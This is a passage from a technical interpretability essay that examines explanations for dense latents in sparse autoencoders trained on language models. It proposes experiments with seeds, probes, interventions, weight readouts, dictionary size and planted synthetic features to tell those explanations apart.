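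we could equally describe the matrix as reading f and s separately. But if the rating matters on 2% of tokens and "but" on a different 5%, the first description needs an average of 0.07 subcomponents per token. The second needs both subcomponents on all 7%, or 0.14 on average. Parameter decomposition would therefore favour f + s and f − s, even though both opinions are present on every token.

The method has the same weakness as a sparse autoencoder when the model uses several directions on every token. Subcomponents that the model always needs can be mixed without changing their sum, just as always-on transcoder latents can, so counting the necessary subcomponents can't identify the right ones. It helps only with features that are dense in the activations but used less often, or used by different parts of the model at different times.

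Some evidence suggests that constant use is uncommon. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, most subcomponents were active on only a fraction of tokens. Two exceptions, one in the attention layer's query matrix and one in its key matrix, were active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. They stayed this active despite an additional penalty that rises faster than a subcomponent's frequency, much like the penalty on squared density for autoencoders. If each is the only subcomponent in its matrix that is always in use, it has no other subcomponent to rotate freely with.

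The two subcomponents appear to direct attention to the previous token and other recent ones. Their interaction occurs in several attention heads and is strongest at short distances. The model's position encoding makes attention depend on distance even when the query and key hardly vary, so activations along the directions the subcomponents read could be almost constant. In that case, the model would use a dense direction that has a clear function but carries almost no information about the text. An autoencoder could put the same direction into its decoder bias.

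Parameter decomposition can also handle a variable that occupies several dimensions without splitting it into many narrow parts. If it used a separate subcomponent for each of many directions in a plane, tests that weaken subcomponents would leave several unneeded ones switched on, and their combined output would be wrong. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the number in their main run, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. Subcomponents that work together can then be grouped, so a plane with no preferred axes could count as one component.

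The decomposition is far from a complete account of the model. It uses an average of 205 subcomponents per token. Randomly weakening the unimportant ones raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. The decomposition held up reasonably well against a 20-step search for the most damaging combination of weakenings but failed badly at 160 steps, although the researchers argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable. They also acknowledge that talk of "ground truth" mechanisms in a real network depends on the philosophical assumption that such mechanisms exist.

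This approach uses "true feature" to mean a unit that later layers use. It also requires a test showing that some part of the model reads the direction and that the output depends on it. The definition doesn't require one set of axes for the whole dense subspace. If the model also read 2f + s, as in the earlier variant of the restaurant example, the plane would contain three true features, and any two axes an autoencoder learned would omit at least one.

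## Tests that would tell the explanations apart

The table lists what each explanation predicts for seven tests. The last column gives what an autoencoder should learn from synthetic data built to fit each explanation.

| Explanation | Seeds | Probes | Dissociation | Intervention | Readout | Larger dictionaries | Planted features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear combination hypothesis | Same subspace, different axes | Dense subspace beats the best latent | Latent follows several variables | Candidate axis has fewer side effects than the latent | Later weights favour a few lines that miss the latents | Dense latents persist | Right subspace, wrong axes |
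| Latents already match true features | Same subspace, same axes | Best latent matches the subspace | Latent follows one variable | Latent is as clean as the candidate axis | Favoured lines coincide with the latents | Dense latents persist | Right axes |
| Training artifact | Neither need agree | Subspace adds little | No consistent pattern | Little specific effect | No favoured lines | Number depends on the loss | Dense latents without dense features |
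| Noisy aggregates | Similar subspace, different axes | Whole space beats the subspace | Weak responses to many variables | Many small side effects | More lines than dimensions | Latents split and become rarer | Dense sums of rare features |
| Multi-dimensional variable | Same subspace, different axes | Subspace beats the best latent | Coordinates can't vary independently, or have no natural choice | No axis is cleaner than its neighbours | No favoured lines | Split in few dimensions, persist in many | Arbitrary axes |
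| Context-dependent registers | Same subspace, perhaps same axes | No fixed topic decodes across documents | Latent follows each document's own contrast | Effect changes with the document | One fixed line, or none | Dense latents persist | Stable latent, changing topic |

The seed test can't distinguish the linear combination hypothesis from noisy aggregates or from a variable with no preferred axes, since all three allow the subspace to stay the same across seeds while the axes change. Larger dictionaries would help distinguish it from noisy aggregates, and interventions and readouts would help distinguish it from a variable with no preferred axes. Researchers have run parts of most of these tests, but apparently no one has run any of them in full on dense latents.

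Suppose a model represents the distance a from the start of the sentence and the distance b from the start of the paragraph along perpendicular directions, scaled to have equal variance. Suppose also that a and b have a correlation of 1/3, as in the earlier model of text in which sentences end at random. A latent might track a alone, or it might lie halfway between the two directions and have the value (a + b)/√2. The numbers in this example do not come from a real model.

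### Comparing seeds

In the seed test, a researcher trains several autoencoders that differ only in their random seed, then computes the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by their dense latents. These angles need to be compared with the angles between random subspaces, which depend on the number of dimensions. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space have a median principal angle of about 83° and a smallest angle above 70°. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the median is about 78° and the smallest about 60°.

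Random subspaces are a weak baseline because any method that reduces reconstruction error tends to find the directions of greatest variance. A stronger one would use sets of ordinary latents that account for as much variance as the dense ones.

The next step is to match individual latents between seeds. If the axes are free to rotate, the cosines of the matched latents should look like those of a random rotation within the shared subspace. Reporting these cosines directly would be better than counting how many exceed 0.7, because latents that rotate freely in two or three dimensions can still pass a threshold that low.

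Another control is to train autoencoders on a model with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable. Language-model descriptions of the latents could still score well, so a plausible description is poor evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned. Nobody seems to have used this control for dense latents. If the same dense subspace appeared in an untrained model, it would probably come from the architecture or the input text rather than from learned features.

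The seed comparison in the workshop paper on high-frequency latents needs repeating with numbers that others can compare to a baseline.

### Probing for a named variable

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained on labelled examples to predict a variable from a network's activations. For a variable such as sentence position, the test compares three probes. The first uses the best single antipodal pair, the second uses the whole dense subspace, and the third uses the whole activation space.

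In the worked example, a latent that tracks only sentence position accounts for all of the variance in sentence position. The halfway latent has a correlation of 0.82 with sentence position, so it accounts for 67% of that variance. It also accounts for 67% of the variance in paragraph position. A probe with access to both dimensions can undo the mixing and account for all of the variance in either case.

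The expected gap grows with the number of features that mix. If the dense subspace has 20 dimensions with equal variance in each and its axes are arbitrary, the best of 20 perpendicular axes will account for only about 25% of the variance along a randomly chosen direction, on average. In a plane, the best of two axes will account for about 82%. The probe test is therefore much more sensitive to mixing throughout a large subspace than to mixing within pairs. Researchers should also choose the best latent on one set of text and score it on another, since the best of a hundred latents will look better than it is on the text used to choose it.

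Comparing a probe on the dense subspace with one on the whole space tests the claim that the dense latents span the feature. If the whole-space probe does much better, the feature may lie partly outside the dense subspace, or the probe may be combining correlated information from rarer latents, such as those for capitalised words that often begin sentences. Removing the dense subspace and retraining the probe would show how well it can predict the variable without that subspace.

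Sun and colleagues measured how well single latents track position but did not compare them with the best direction in the dense subspace or in the whole space. The closest benchmark result covers all latents, not just dense ones. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 65,000 latents on 113 classification datasets. The best single latent averaged 76.3% accuracy, and a probe using five latents averaged 80.0%. Repeating the evaluation with other seeds changed these averages by about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, so the gap is not evaluation noise.

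Mixing could cause such a gap, but so could a concept that corresponds to several true features. Chanin gives the example of "is letter L", which a model might represent as separate features for capital L and lowercase l. Two perfectly aligned latents would then predict the concept better than either alone.

### What a successful probe leaves open

The main danger in the probe test is mistaking the probe's direction for the true axis. A supervised probe can find a good direction for almost any variable related to the activations. In the worked example, a researcher who labelled text with either 2a − b or (a + b)/√2 would get a perfect probe, even though neither quantity is one of the model's two features.

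Changing the axes does not affect a probe that uses the whole subspace. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a short proof. If a rotation Q changes the latent values from z to Qᵀz, a probe with weights Qᵀw on the new values gives the same output as one with weights w on the old values, because (Qᵀw)ᵀ(Qᵀz) = wᵀz. A successful probe on the subspace is therefore evidence that the variable is there, but not evidence for one basis over another. A probe on a single latent depends on the axes, so the test compares it with a probe on the whole subspace.

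Smith and colleagues encountered this ambiguity when they tried to detect harmful requests to a chat model. A linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak prompts absent from its training data. A single latent could not fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. The researchers suggested that the autoencoder might have failed to learn a concept the model has, or that the model might have no such concept and the probe might be combining many others.

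Synthetic data remove part of this uncertainty. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark of artificial activations with known features. Linear probes detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best autoencoders reached about 0.88. A probe can therefore find a true feature better than an autoencoder does, but in a language model it is hard to know whether the probe's target is a true feature.

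Several controls deal with different ways in which a probe can mislead:

- Random labels test whether the probe is memorising. With no more examples than dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any labels at all. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks give each word type a random label and train a second probe on those labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.
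- A surface baseline tests whether the labels are easy to guess from the text. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model trained on benchmark questions, requires both a random-label control and the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences. Smith and colleagues found such differences in their own data, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them.
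- A split by word keeps the probe from relying on particular words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, argues that control tasks do not suit its setting and puts different words in the training and test sets. For sentence position, a researcher could also compare occurrences of the same word, such as "of", early and late in sentences.
- Decoy variables test whether the latents favour the named variable. A researcher could choose random directions in the dense subspace and measure how well the best latent predicts each of them. If the best latent does no better for sentence position than for these decoys, the test gives no reason to think that the axes are aligned with it.

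Only the decoys directly test the choice of axes. A mixture of two true features would pass the other three controls, since a probe can read it from the activations without memorising anything. *Excess Separability* also points out that a negative result shows only that a linear probe could not find the variable where the researchers looked in the network.

Even if a probe decodes a variable perfectly, the model may not use that variable. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) cites earlier evidence that representations can contain properties the original task does not need. Researchers need to change the activation or examine the weights before calling a probe's direction a true feature, meaning one that later layers use.

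### Separating variables that usually occur together

*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Sentence and paragraph position are correlated but can vary separately, so the dissociation test uses text in which each changes while the other stays fixed.

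Paragraph distance can't be shorter than sentence distance, so some combinations of the two are impossible. The four in this table are all possible, and all occur after a paragraph's first sentence. For simplicity, the table codes the shorter distance as −1 and the longer as +1. The last column shows a single feature that responds only when both distances are short.

| Tokens since sentence start | Tokens since paragraph start | Sentence feature | Halfway mixture | Feature for both distances short |
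|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | −1 | −1.41 | 1 |
| 20 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 80 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 80 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The sentence feature does not change when only paragraph distance changes. The mixture responds to both variables, and moving from 5 to 20 tokens into the sentence raises it by 1.41 at either paragraph distance. If the model represented distance on another scale, such as a logarithmic one, the size of this increase would differ, but it would still be the same at both paragraph distances. Moving further into the sentence lowers the last feature at the shorter paragraph distance but has no effect on it at the longer one.

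This test could help explain the layer-5 latent that responds to the beginnings of sentences, especially topic sentences. If its response is the sum of two separate effects, the latent looks like a mixture. If it responds only to a particular combination, it more likely represents a single variable of another kind. Researchers should measure the activation's projection onto the decoder vector, because a latent's threshold can make a sum look like a response to a combination.

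Sentence and paragraph distance are uncorrelated in the dissociated text, so a pure sentence latent's correlation with paragraph position would fall from 0.33 to zero. The halfway latent's correlation would fall only from 0.82 to 0.71.

Researchers could select suitable tokens from ordinary text. Sun and colleagues used a sample of about 5 million tokens for position. Under the earlier model of text, in which sentences average 20 tokens, a sample that large should contain roughly 350 to 1,200 tokens at each of these exact combinations. But tokens late in long paragraphs may come disproportionately from certain kinds of writing, so the selected groups could differ in other ways.

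Editing passages gives more control. Moving a paragraph break one sentence earlier changes paragraph distance without changing any words. Replacing a full stop with a semicolon changes sentence distance without moving the paragraph break. The paragraph edit would have to produce a believable paragraph, because the paragraph latent that Sun and colleagues examined did not respond to newlines added only for formatting. Their check distinguished paragraph breaks from formatting newlines, but not paragraph position from sentence position, so this test has been only partly run.

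*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) gives an example of the design. Its prompts list 20 objects, in random order, and the boxes that contain them. One probe predicts an item's position in the list, and another predicts the object. Because the two labels are independent, a position probe can't succeed by recognising particular objects. The researchers train on 1,000 prompts, test on 1,000 others and repeat the procedure eight times. A test of dense latents would need the same kind of design, but it would also have to measure the latents' own projections.

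To test whether a latent is a register, a researcher could use the same two topics in many documents and change which one comes first or which is the main subject. A latent with a fixed topic should respond to that topic every time, while a register might respond to whichever topic has a certain role in the document.

### Moving along an axis

An intervention tests whether the model treats a direction as a separate variable. The researcher adds a small amount of the candidate axis to the activation, then does the same with the latent's decoder vector. The two additions should change the intended behaviour equally, so that their side effects are comparable.

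In the worked example, moving one unit along the sentence axis makes the model behave as if it were further into the sentence. Moving 1.41 units along the halfway latent produces the same change, but also moves paragraph position by one unit. A researcher could detect this difference by measuring the probability that a full stop comes next in the middle of a sentence, and the probability of a paragraph break just after a full stop.

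| Invented outcome | No change | Sentence axis | Halfway latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop next, mid-sentence | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Paragraph break, after a full stop | 30% | 30% | 42% |

Finding the candidate axis takes care because the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction along which the model writes it. Suppose the directions for sentence and paragraph position had a cosine of 0.5 instead of being perpendicular. A probe would have to be perpendicular to the paragraph direction to read sentence position without interference. Moving the activation along this probe would raise sentence position but lower paragraph position by half as much. A researcher who used the probe as the candidate axis might then wrongly conclude that the latent was cleaner.

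The dissociated text provides a better candidate direction. If two sets of tokens differ only in sentence position, the difference between their average activations points along the direction that encodes sentence position. The intervention should then use new text, so that the same sampling noise does not affect both steps.

Large movements along any direction can also change the model's confidence through RMSNorm, the rescaling step. To rule this out, researchers could freeze the scaling factor, as Sun and colleagues did for the entropy pair. They could also compare the results with those from random directions in the dense subspace. The random directions also test whether any axis is preferred. If every direction in a plane changes its own combination of behaviours equally cleanly, a variable with no preferred axes is a better explanation than two separate features.

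Sun and colleagues steered with dense latents and removed them, but they had no candidate axes for comparison. The RAVEL benchmark comes closer to the full design. It tests whether intervening on latents can change one attribute that a model predicts for an entity without affecting related attributes, and scores both the intended change and how well the related attributes are preserved. Chanin ran it five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder. A difference between two single runs could be noise if it was less than 0.075 for the intended-change score or less than 0.004 for the combined score.

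Two similar benchmarks are less suitable. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents that a probe for one class depends on most, then compares the damage to that probe with the damage to probes for other classes. Spurious Correlation Removal tests whether removing latents can correct a deliberately biased probe. Chanin found that, with 500 latents removed, both scores fell as autoencoders trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder was better. On synthetic data, the Spurious Correlation Removal score also became negatively correlated with true quality when many latents were removed. He recommends against using either benchmark to evaluate autoencoders.

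### Directions that later layers read

The readout test looks for preferred directions in the model's weights. Each neuron in a later layer has a vector of input weights and responds to the activation's component along that vector. A researcher can project these vectors onto the dense subspace and see whether many of the projections point along the same few lines. The same method works for the directions that attention heads read.

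Chance alignment is easy to rule out in a large subspace. In 20 dimensions, only about one random direction in 2,400 has an absolute cosine above 0.7 with a given line, so if dozens of neurons out of several thousand read nearly the same direction, that would be far more than chance predicts. In a plane, about half of all directions are that close to a given line, so the test would need a much higher cosine threshold.

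The weights alone can still mislead. RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor before it enters a layer, so the calculation has to include those factors. A direction with little variance may also need large weights to have any effect. Researchers could therefore rank the neurons by how much each direction changes their output on real text. Repeating the test on ordinary latents with similar variance would show whether this clustering is specific to the dense subspace.

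If the linear combination hypothesis is correct, the weights should favour a few lines that do not match the latents. A match would support the view that the latents are already aligned. If there are more lines than dimensions, the subspace may contain many rare features, or different parts of the model may use different combinations of the same dense features, as in the restaurant example. Checking which text each line matters on would help distinguish these cases.

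So far, researchers have mainly applied this idea to the unembedding matrix. Sun and colleagues found the alphabet and nullspace latents by comparing dense latents with that matrix. This comparison can't determine the axes of sentence and paragraph position in the early layers, because many later layers may read those features before the unembedding matrix does. Parameter decomposition has found directions that the weights of a small language model read, but nobody appears to have compared such directions with the dense latents of an autoencoder for the same layer.

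### Larger dictionaries and other sparsity levels

A larger dictionary can give rare features their own latents. In the earlier example, a latent is active on about 30% of tokens because it responds to 360 rare features. If a larger autoencoder gives 270 of those features their own latents, the remaining 90 will activate the old one on about 9% of tokens. A latent for a feature that the model itself uses on 30% of tokens should not become rarer in this way.

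A falling density is not enough to show that a latent is an aggregate, though, because a larger dictionary can also split a real dense feature, for instance into a code latent and a dialogue latent. The new decoder vectors help distinguish the two cases. If the old latent was an equal sum of 360 perpendicular features, its decoder vector should have a cosine of only about 0.05 with each of them. The parts of a split dense feature should each keep a substantial component along the old latent's direction.

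For this test, it would therefore be better to compare the dense subspaces in small and large dictionaries, and how much of the activations' variance each accounts for, than to count the dense latents. A variable with two or three dimensions might still disappear from the dense subspace by splitting into many narrow latents.

Researchers should also vary the average number of active latents separately from the dictionary size, since setting it wrong can itself cause features to mix. A high number may also make the axes less stable. In GPT-2 TopK autoencoders, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents rose from 5.3% at k = 32 to 11.8% at k = 80. Most of these latents were rarely active, so the figures do not show how dense latents would respond.

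Sun and colleagues reported the effect of both settings only for the latents near the direction of greatest variance, and those latents persisted. Gemma Scope also includes the larger layer-12 autoencoder that Chanin tested, so researchers could begin this comparison without training anything new.

### Planting dense features in synthetic data

With synthetic data, researchers can choose which features are dense and check whether an autoencoder finds their axes. Most published experiments use features that are too rare for this test. For example, *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 100 features in 50 dimensions, with exactly five active in each sample. In its data, only a constant offset is always present, and a decoder bias can represent it.

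*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK autoencoder recovered nearly all of them in one of the paper's two settings. Autoencoders can therefore fail to recover features that aren't dense, so an experiment with planted dense features needs a comparison group of rare features that the same autoencoder can recover.

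An autoencoder can also produce a dense code when the true features are sparse. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on data in which some features occurred only when others did. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the autoencoders recovered all the features. A typical latent had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true feature, and the learned codes were about ten times as dense as the true ones. The runs covered only 10 of the 165 planned combinations of settings. The results weaken the inference that a dense latent represents a dense feature, but they do not explain why removing one subspace from Gemma 2 2B's activations eliminated nearly all of its dense latents.

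SynthSAEBench is closer to the scale of a real model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some of the features are correlated, and many are arranged in hierarchies. On average, 34 features are active at a time, and the most frequent has a base probability of 0.4. By the benchmark's formula, only about fifteen features are active on more than a tenth of samples. The reported scores are averages over thousands of latents, so an autoencoder could mix all fifteen of these features with almost no effect on its scores.

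When active, the benchmark's features also take positive values that vary only moderately, whereas antipodal pairs suggest variables that take both signs. The distribution of these values could matter too. Standard L1 autoencoders performed poorly in the standard setting, but when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the values vary much more, these autoencoders matched the true directions better than any other type.

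Their earlier experiment with five features, each active 40% of the time, came closer to the required density. But the features were perpendicular and off most of the time, so sparsity could still help identify the axes. Gerasimov and colleagues planted a crowded plane, but the features inside it were rarely active.

A more direct test would plant perhaps 20 features with densities from 0.4 to 1 among thousands of rare ones. Some would take both signs, and their values would follow Gaussian, Laplace or uniform distributions. The researchers would vary the overlap between directions, train autoencoders with several sparsity methods and score the dense features separately. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proves that features interfering with many others can shrink or vanish from the learned code, so the scores should distinguish a missing feature from one that is mixed with others.

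Researchers could also test the stability boundary described earlier for L1 autoencoders. They could take two independent Gaussian features whose directions have a cosine of 0.2, increase the density from 70% to 90%, and check whether the axes begin to drift near the predicted 80%. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders might lose the axes at a different density, or lose them gradually.

Researchers could then add the same planted features to real GPT-2 activations. This would preserve the correlations and rare features that synthetic data may leave out, and the planted features would still provide a few known axes to look for. If an autoencoder recovered the planted subspace but not its axes, the mechanism behind the linear combination hypothesis would be strong enough to produce skewed dense latents in realistic conditions. GPT-2 would not use the added features, so the experiment could test the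 autoencoder but could not show whether GPT-2 has dense features of its own.
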